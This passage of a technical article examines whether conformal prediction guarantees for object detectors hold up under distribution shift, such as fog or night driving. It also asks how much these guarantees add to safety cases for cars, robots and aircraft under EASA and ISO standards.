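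The decaying weights also reduce the effective sample size. They add up to at most 99, however many images the engineer labels, so the correction for the new image is at least 1/100 and a limit below 1% is impossible. Choosing weights only to minimize the extra term would give every calibration image a weight of zero, which removes the error from the shift but leaves no calibration data.

The study tested the rule on simulated sequences of 2,000 examples with up to ten labels each. The loss was the fraction of true labels the prediction left out, with a limit of 0.2. The table shows average losses over ten trials.

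| Sequence | Ordinary CRC | CRC with decaying weights |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two sudden changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The weights brought the average loss back below the limit after both kinds of change, partly because new labelled examples arrived at every step, so calibration soon included data from after each change. Both methods also refitted the prediction model at every step, which isn't possible with a frozen detector. The results are encouraging for slow changes, but they don't show how the rule would perform with a detector.

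Weights can also depend on similarity to the new input instead of age. In the study's question-answering experiment, giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new one kept the risk at 0.30 and reduced the average number of answers per question from 24.6 to 23.0. Calibration for a detector could likewise give more weight to foggy images when the new image looks foggy, but the theorem's bound on the loss then uses an average distance that depends on the weights.

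This rule works with any detector that has a monotone loss. It suits a fixed camera whose operator labels some new images every week. A car that enters fog has no recent labels from that fog. If all its calibration images are from clear days, the extra term is close to 1 with either set of weights. As of November 2026, Taylor and colleagues had found no case where such weighting was used for a detector's confidence threshold in bad weather.

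### Planning for a worst case

An engineer who cannot predict how conditions will change may still be willing to assume a limit on how much they will change. Worst-case calibration chooses a threshold that keeps the guarantee for every distribution within a distance ρ of the calibration distribution. This set of distributions is called a ball of radius ρ.

The simplest version measures the shift by total variation distance. A shift of at most ρ can raise the expected loss by at most *B*ρ, so running CRC with a limit of α − *B*ρ keeps the expected loss within α. For α = 0.1, *B* = 1 and ρ = 0.03, the engineer calibrates to 0.07. If ρ is 0.1 or more, the limit is zero or negative, leaving no useful threshold.

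Another family of distances, the f-divergences, averages a convex function of the ratio *q*/*p*. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) summarises a method by Cauchois and colleagues for balls defined by these distances. For each radius, the method finds a stricter error level that keeps coverage on target for every distribution in the ball.

The calculation is short for a yes-or-no miss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a widely used f-divergence. If the miss rate in calibration is *a*, the highest possible rate in deployment is the value *b* above *a* that solves

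$$b\ln\frac{b}{a} + (1-b)\ln\frac{1-b}{1-a} = \rho.$$

To keep *b* at 5%, the engineer has to calibrate to 2.5% for a radius of 0.01 and to 1% for a radius of 0.041. Running CRC with the stricter limit then keeps the expected miss rate at or below 5% for every distribution in the ball. A stricter limit can also cause more false alarms. In Sandireddy's fire study, tightening the limit from 5% to 1% quadrupled them for YOLOv8n.

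The radius is hard to choose. Suppose the calibration miss fraction in the weather study by Taylor and colleagues was exactly 20%. A ball that includes the foggy images (25.1%) then needs a radius of at least 0.008, and one that includes the worst night images (36%) needs at least 0.069. An engineer who had measured only fog would have chosen a radius about nine times too small for night. Measuring the night-time shift would again require labelled night images, which the engineer could instead use to calibrate for night directly. Gibbs and Candès make a related point about the method of Cauchois and colleagues, which has no deployment data for estimating the size of the shift.

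An f-divergence such as Kullback–Leibler is also infinite if deployment produces images that never occur in calibration. Distances based on how far scores move avoid this problem. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) builds on the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the scores of one distribution must move to match the other. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which separates small changes to most scores from arbitrary changes to a few.

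A fire alarm example shows how this second distance tightens a threshold. Suppose the engineer assumes that new conditions lower an image's top score by at most 0.05, except in 2% of images, where the score can change by any amount. To stay within a 5% miss limit, the alarm can then miss only 3% of the ordinary images. With 999 calibration images, the engineer takes the 30th lowest score instead of the 50th and subtracts 0.05. If the 30th lowest score is 0.22, the threshold becomes 0.17.

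These assumptions are easier to discuss than a divergence of 0.041, because an engineer can add artificial fog to labelled images and see how far the scores fall, though real fog may not have the same effect. A Wasserstein limit is even less specific, because an average movement of 0.001 allows 2% of the scores to fall by 0.05, or 0.2% to fall by 0.5.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) uses unlabelled deployment data and optimal transport to estimate how much coverage is lost under a shift, and to reduce that loss. For a detector, unlabelled images provide the scores of the proposed boxes but not which objects lack a good box, so estimating the extra misses would require a further assumption about those objects.

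Worst-case calibration needs no information at run time and works with any detector whose miss rate can go low enough. In some conditions, the YOLOv8x detector in the weather study could not have met a miss-rate limit much below 20%, because too many objects had no matching box.

### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès make no assumption about the distribution and correct the threshold after each error instead. Images arrive one at a time. For image *t*, the system calibrates its threshold in the usual way, but at a working level $\alpha_t$ instead of α. It then learns whether it made an error ($\text{err}_t = 1$) or not ($\text{err}_t = 0$), and updates the level:

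$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each error lowers the level by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The level therefore stays roughly steady when there is one error in every ten predictions, which is the target rate of 10%.

The long-run guarantee follows by adding up the updates:

$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

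The level can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Once it is below zero, the system uses its most cautious setting, which by assumption makes no errors, so the level rises again. The sum therefore stays bounded, and

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For *T* = 1,000, γ = 0.01 and $\alpha_1$ = α = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.91/10 = 0.091. The error rate over 1,000 images is therefore between 0.9% and 19.1%. Over 10,000 images, it is between 9.1% and 10.9%. These limits hold for every sequence of images, including those in which the weather changes.

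They assume that the most cautious setting makes no errors. This assumption fails when the network proposes no box for an object. If this happens in 15% of images, the miss rate can't settle at 10%, and the level keeps falling without effect. As with CRC, the remedy is a fallback that counts as error-free.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on 12 stocks, predicting how strongly each price would move from one day to the next. With a 90% target, coverage over periods of about two years stayed within the range expected from chance. A fixed level failed clearly on four stocks, in one case during the 2008 financial crisis.

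In stock forecasting, each error is known by the next day, but a detector's output doesn't show which objects it missed. A lidar sensor or a later frame may reveal some misses, and human annotators can find most of the rest after days or weeks. If the system learns of only half its misses and counts the others as successes, an update that targets a 10% miss rate will settle at an observed rate of 10% but a true rate of 20%.

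Delays weaken the guarantee too. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers late feedback when a system can track only a limited number of pending cases. It describes an earlier analysis that divides a delayed sequence among interleaved copies of the method. If each label arrives 100 images late, the analysis uses 100 copies, each with its own level. Reaching the margin of 0.091 then takes 100,000 images instead of 1,000. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) also studies coverage under delays.

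**Bursts of errors.** The bound covers only the long-run average error rate. A system that kept no boxes in every tenth image and all boxes in the others would also have a long-run error rate of about 10%. Bursts of errors can occur in ordinary operation too. Starting from a level of 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the update can take 12 consecutive errors to reach the most cautious setting. Bursts can last longer after an easy stretch, because the level rises when the detector makes few errors. After 200 images without an error, the level is 0.3, and if the car then enters fog, the detector could make 34 errors in a row before the level drops below zero. A larger γ shortens such bursts but makes the threshold less stable.

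*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) measures bursts with a counter of consecutive errors. If errors were independent and occurred 10% of the time, the counter would average 1/9. On real data, controlling only long-run coverage at 90% left the average above 1/9, so the study also adjusted the level to control the counter.

The same study includes a video task, estimating the distance to each point in the scene. When the method controlled coverage only over the whole image, coverage at the centre fell below 60% in 17% of the time steps. Adding a second limit for the centre reduced this share to 9.9%. The centre often matters most for a driving system, so an average over the image can hide serious errors, as an average over time can.

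*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods and adapts to the size of the shift, but its method also requires observing the errors. *AdaptNC* (2026), an online method for autonomous systems, adapts the score as well as the threshold. No published study appears to adjust an object detector's confidence threshold this way, and a likely reason is that misses are not labeled promptly.

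### What a shift alarm certifies

A system can also keep its original threshold and test continuously whether conditions have changed. A conformal test martingale runs this test through a series of bets, like the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound, but it bets against exchangeability. The system computes a score for each new image, such as its contrast, and ranks that score among all earlier ones. If the images are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

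Suppose a gambler starts with one unit and always bets half the money that the next image will rank in the lower half for contrast. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. Under exchangeability, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%. A test that raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

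After months of normal operation the gambler has lost almost everything, which would delay the alarm. One remedy is to restart at one unit whenever the money falls below that amount. False alarms can then eventually occur, but with an alarm level of 10,000 units they are at least 10,000 images apart on average. If fog puts 80% of new images in the lower half, the money grows by about 20% per image and the alarm sounds after about 50 images.

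Successive video frames violate the test's exchangeability assumption, because a single tunnel can produce hundreds of low-contrast frames in a row. Using one image per journey makes the assumption more plausible, but collecting 50 images then takes 50 journeys. The test is therefore better suited to lasting changes, such as a new camera or a dirty lens, than to brief ones, such as a fog bank.

An alarm is evidence that the distribution of the chosen score has changed, but it does not show that the detector misses more objects. Evening light, for example, can lower contrast without affecting detection much. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence, because the test may need more images or the change may not affect the score. If the score is the average confidence of the kept boxes, it could even rise when the detector misses more objects. The gambler could bet directly that the miss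 fraction exceeds its limit, but this again needs labelled images from deployment.

An alarm does not restore the original guarantee, so the system needs a fallback. It can hand control to a person, stop, or switch to a threshold calibrated for the new condition. For lasting changes, engineers can label new images and recalibrate. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* restored coverage in a new domain with 1,000 images from that domain. None of these measures restores the guarantee for images that the system processed between the change and the alarm.

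*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) combines a shift alarm with importance weighting. When the alarm goes off, the system estimates weights from unlabelled examples and recalibrates without new labels. The paper lists several flaws in its test, including that the calibration set contained only harmless examples and every example after the shift counted as harmful. The labels therefore changed along with the inputs, and weights based on inputs alone cannot correct for that.

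It is safer to check the weights first. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests, as new inputs arrive, whether a proposed weighting makes the calibration data resemble those inputs in chosen respects. The check needs no labels, but it can't confirm that the same image would still get the same labels.

| Method | Main assumption | Information needed at run time |
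|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Only the mix of images has changed, and calibration includes every kind | The weight of each new image, such as its weather and the new weather mix |
| Fixed down-weighting | The most heavily weighted images resemble the new one; otherwise an unknown term remains | Recent labelled images if conditions keep changing |
| Worst-case calibration | The shift stays within the chosen radius | None |
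| Online adjustment | The most cautious setting makes no errors | A prompt label for every miss |
| Shift alarm with fallback | Images are exchangeable until the change, and the fallback is safe | A score for each new image |

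## How much does such a guarantee add to a safety case?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main claim might be that a car with automatic emergency braking is safe enough on city streets in daylight. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones about the brakes, the software and the camera, and support each with tests, calculations or operating records. A calibrated limit on misses could support one of the smaller claims, but safety engineers seldom set their targets as a share of objects or images.

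Safety engineers usually count dangerous failures per hour or per demand. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as a pedestrian stepping in front of the car. For large aircraft, regulators accept a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours. In European railway signalling, the functions with the strictest rating must have a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours.

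| | Conformal guarantee for a detector | Target in a safety case |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Average loss, such as the miss fraction | Frequency of dangerous events |
| Unit | Image or object | Hour or demand |
| Where it applies | Images exchangeable with the calibration images | The stated operating domain, such as certain roads, speeds and weather |
| Usual size | Mostly 1–20% in detector studies | Down to one in a billion per hour |

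### From frames to encounters

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 2% of frames, and the car brakes if it finds the pedestrian in at least one of five consecutive frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. If they are fully dependent, a pedestrian missed in one frame is missed in all five, and the probability stays at 2%.

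The first figure no longer holds if even a small group of pedestrians is consistently hard to detect. Suppose the detector never finds 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of dark clothing, and misses each of the others independently in about 1% of frames. The average miss rate is still 2%, but the car fails to brake for 1% of pedestrians, about three million times the rate under independence.

The conformal guarantee justifies neither 3 in a billion nor 2% as the chance of missing someone in five frames in a row. It only limits an average over single images, so the lower figure depends on the added assumption that errors in successive frames are independent. Missing all five frames can't be more likely than missing the first, but the chance of missing the first may be above 2%. The 2% limit applies to the average over images like those in the calibration set, and the frames just before a collision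 are not a typical sample of them. Many may show someone stepping out from between parked cars, and the detector may miss far more than 2% of such people.

The effect of dependence also changes with the braking rule. If the car guards against false alarms by braking only after it finds the pedestrian in all five frames, it fails in 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% of encounters when misses are independent and in 2% when they are fully dependent.

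An engineer calculates the failure rate per hour by multiplying the number of encounters per hour by the probability of failure per encounter. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, and the target is one failure to brake in 100 million hours. The car may then fail in at most one encounter in 100,000. Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a failure.

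Engineers therefore often combine sensors. If a camera and a radar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. If they fail in the same conditions, the joint rate can be as high as 1%. An engineer can avoid assuming independence by testing the pair as one system, with a loss of 1 when neither sensor finds the pedestrian in time. But certifying a joint rate of one in 10,000 this way takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint failure, so the engineer loses most of the reduction in testing that multiplying the two rates would allow.

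### A robot among chairs

The unit of calibration can be a whole task instead of a single frame. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) calibrated a detector this way for a four-legged robot that had to cross rooms without hitting chairs. The pretrained detector drew three-dimensional boxes around obstacles, and a planner chose a path through the remaining space.

Each calibration example was an entire room, scored by the smallest margin that, added to every predicted box, enclosed all the chairs from every viewpoint. By the rank argument, a margin set to a suitably high calibration score encloses all the chairs in a new room with the chosen probability. Dixit and colleagues allowed a 15% chance of failure and used the Beta distribution to make that limit hold with 99% confidence over the draw of calibration rooms. In their example of 400 rooms, the margin has to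 be large enough in about 89% of them instead of 85%.

Taking the worst viewpoint also avoids a problem that per-image calibration has in any system that acts on its detections. A robot's detector affects where it goes and therefore what it sees. Adding margins changes the robot's path, so images collected along the old path no longer represent what it will see. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. A margin that works from every viewpoint works along any path. For the same reason, a detector calibrated on images from human driving may perform differently once its detections guide the car.

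The robot treats a place as free once any view has shown it to be free, so the large areas that the margins block at first shrink quickly. This would be dangerous if the guarantee covered only single views. If each view had an independent 2% chance of wrongly clearing a chair, the chance that at least one of 100 views would clear it would be 87%. Here the margin counts as working in a room only if it works for every view there. When it does, no chair lies in the space marked free and a planner that keeps to this space cannot hit one, so the limit on detection failures is also a limit on collisions.

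Dixit and colleagues also calibrated the same detector to the same 15% limit by averaging errors over viewpoints as well as rooms. This gave a margin of 2 centimetres, compared with 73 centimetres when they calibrated for the worst viewpoint. They tested both margins in 30 arrangements of four to eight real chairs in a room 8 metres square. With the larger margin, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of the trials. With the smaller one, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Both margins came from a conformal calculation with the same nominal limit, so the different results came from the choice between averaging over viewpoints and using the worst one.

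In simulation, the robot had no collisions in 100 new rooms when using the method, but it reached its goal slightly less often than with the comparison methods. The larger margin turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle almost two metres wide, at least until further views shrink it.

The real trials provide weaker evidence than the simulated ones. Dixit and colleagues calibrated the margin on simulated rooms, so the theorem did not strictly cover real ones. From 27 safe trials out of 30, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the collision rate is below about 24%. The calibration also used a fixed sample of viewpoints, because checking every one is infeasible. The method assumes that obstacles stand still, so a street with moving pedestrians would need a different argument, and a 15% chance of collision would be unacceptable there.

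*Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) also connects calibrated obstacle regions to a robot's controller, using a guarantee that holds with high probability over calibration sets.

### Finding the runway

Aircraft engineers have tried conformal prediction on runway detection, the first stage of a camera-based landing. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned YOLOv5 and YOLOv6 detectors on aerial images and added conformal margins to the predicted runway boxes. They also proposed a version of mean average precision that accounts for the conformal guarantee. They aim to help such systems towards certification.

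A landing system needs to know where the aircraft is relative to the runway, so a safety case would have to convert the margin from pixels into metres, which depends on distance. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes runway approaches between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from touchdown. If a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a margin of 5 pixels corresponds to about 15 metres at 3 nautical miles and 40 centimetres at 0.08. A guarantee averaged over all images also allows failures to cluster in the last seconds of the approach, when the crew has the least time to correct them.

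*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that goes beyond detection to calculate the aircraft's position, but it has no conformal guarantee. Its network locates points on the runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. A check adapted from satellite navigation then rejects outputs when the points and the calculated position disagree too much. This is closer to what a pilot needs, since the system can report that it has no usable position. Its uncertainty estimates are supported by measurements on runway images, not by a finite-sample theorem.

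### Which misses cause harm

Even a correct miss rate per encounter can be a poor measure of danger. In a street image with 19 people on the pavement and one in front of the car, missing any one of them gives a miss fraction of 1/20, or 5%. A detector that always misses the person in front of the car and finds everyone else would meet a 5% limit on such images.

An engineer can change the loss to reflect this. If the person in front has a weight of 19 and the others a weight of 1 each, missing that person gives a loss of 19/38, or 50%, and missing one of the others gives 1/38, or 2.6%. CRC still applies, because the weights depend only on the annotations and finding more people can only lower the loss. Someone then has to choose and defend the weights, for example by estimating how likely each kind of miss is to cause an injury.

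Detections must also come early enough for the car to stop. If a car needs 22 metres to stop and first detects a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the detection is too late, even though it counts as a success in that frame. For emergency braking, a suitable loss would assign each encounter a 1 if the detector fails to find the pedestrian before the car comes within its stopping distance, and a 0 otherwise. False alarms would still need a separate limit.

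### What official texts ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published detailed guidance on machine learning in March 2024 as Issue 02 of its concept paper. If a safety assessment needs numbers, the applicant's performance metrics should conservatively estimate how often each failure mode occurs. EASA also expects applicants to analyse how post-processing, which for a detector would include the confidence threshold and NMS, changes these probabilities.

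One of the suggested routes uses generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model performs on new data than on the data used to measure it. EASA describes them as bounds "for almost all data sets on average over all inputs". A high-probability guarantee has this form, but CRC's guarantee does not, because it averages over calibration sets too. EASA adds that applicants must take into account that such errors are averages. It accepts bounds based on either the model's complexity or its performance on held-out data. Andéol and colleagues note that complexity-based bounds are often too loose for industrial use. Calibration falls under the held-out data approach.

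The three safety assessment objectives in EASA's concept paper do not mention conformal prediction, though an applicant could offer it as evidence for them. EASA concedes that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further study. For now, even with a very good calibration result, it will not accept a machine-learning component at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

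EASA requires more than good average performance across the operating domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), applicants need evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and one suggested approach is to divide it into small cells. Splitting each of the six quantities that describe a runway approach into five bands gives 15,625 cells. Calibrating each cell separately for a 5% limit on the miss rate would take at least 19 images per cell, or almost 300,000 in total. Calibrating only the overall miss rate would take far fewer images, but that rate can hide a cell in which the detector always fails.

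EASA also expects the system to monitor for inputs from outside the domain and to have functions or procedures that keep the operation safe when they occur. If a manufacturer installs redundant components, it has to check that their errors are uncorrelated, so EASA would not accept the multiplied miss rates of a camera and a radar without that check.

Binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03, which extends the concept paper to advanced automation that may operate without a human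 user present. The agency's research also covers statistical guarantees. "Generalisation guarantee" was one of the three main topics of a project it managed on approving machine learning.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a component fault, for example when a camera system fails to recognise a person in an unusual costume. Developers must define an acceptable level of remaining risk and look for scenarios that trigger such failures, including ones nobody had thought of. A calibrated miss rate can serve as a measurement in known scenarios, but it helps less with unknown ones because a rare scenario hardly affects an average. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the AI system and its data.

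The European railway signalling standard EN 50129 requires a safety case, and a detector would be only part of it. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* describes reading a trackside signal as a chain of steps: locating the signal, validating its location and recognising what it shows. The study's guarantee concerns the first step, so a system that locates every signal could still misread a red one.

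### Auditable evidence or false assurance?

The main argument for using conformal methods in a safety case is that an outsider can check them. The methods rest on few assumptions, and an auditor with the frozen detector, the labelled images, the loss and a short formula can recompute the threshold without examining the network's weights or trusting the developer's account of its training.

Recomputing the threshold confirms the arithmetic, but the most doubtful assumption is about where the images came from. If they all come from ten sunny drives, the auditor will get the same threshold as the developer and the same misleading limit. The files also don't show how many detectors the developer tried on the images first. An auditor can largely prevent this second problem by collecting a separate set of images, keeping it secret and running the calibration once. Whether the images are representative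 remains a matter of judgement, which the auditor can examine by comparing when and where they were taken with the stated operating domain.

Critics can reply that the mathematics makes a weak claim look strong, because people may read "guaranteed 98% detection" as a statement about the next pedestrian, or about the safety of the car, when it is an average over images under conditions that may no longer hold. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues more broadly that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can establish correct behaviour for every possible input. It points to formal verification, in which a solver proves properties of a network for all inputs in a region. Researchers used such a solver to prove ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

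Those networks take a few numbers as input, such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so engineers can state precisely what the output should be. Nobody has a comparable formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so labelled examples are hard to avoid for detection. The objection about finite test sets applies equally to the ordinary test results that developers would otherwise present, and conformal methods at least account for sample size.

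Misreading is a more serious danger, because the word "guarantee" makes it likely. A developer can reduce this danger by including the unit, the confidence level and the conditions in the claim. For emergency braking, the claim might read: "With 95% confidence, the detector fails to find the pedestrian before the stopping distance in at most 1% of encounters on dry city streets in daylight, if future encounters resemble the 500 in the calibration set." The developer needs separate evidence for the last condition, both before and after approval. EASA already requires applicants to identify data to record in service, partly to check for distribution shift, and to define in advance the thresholds that will show whether their design assumptions still hold.
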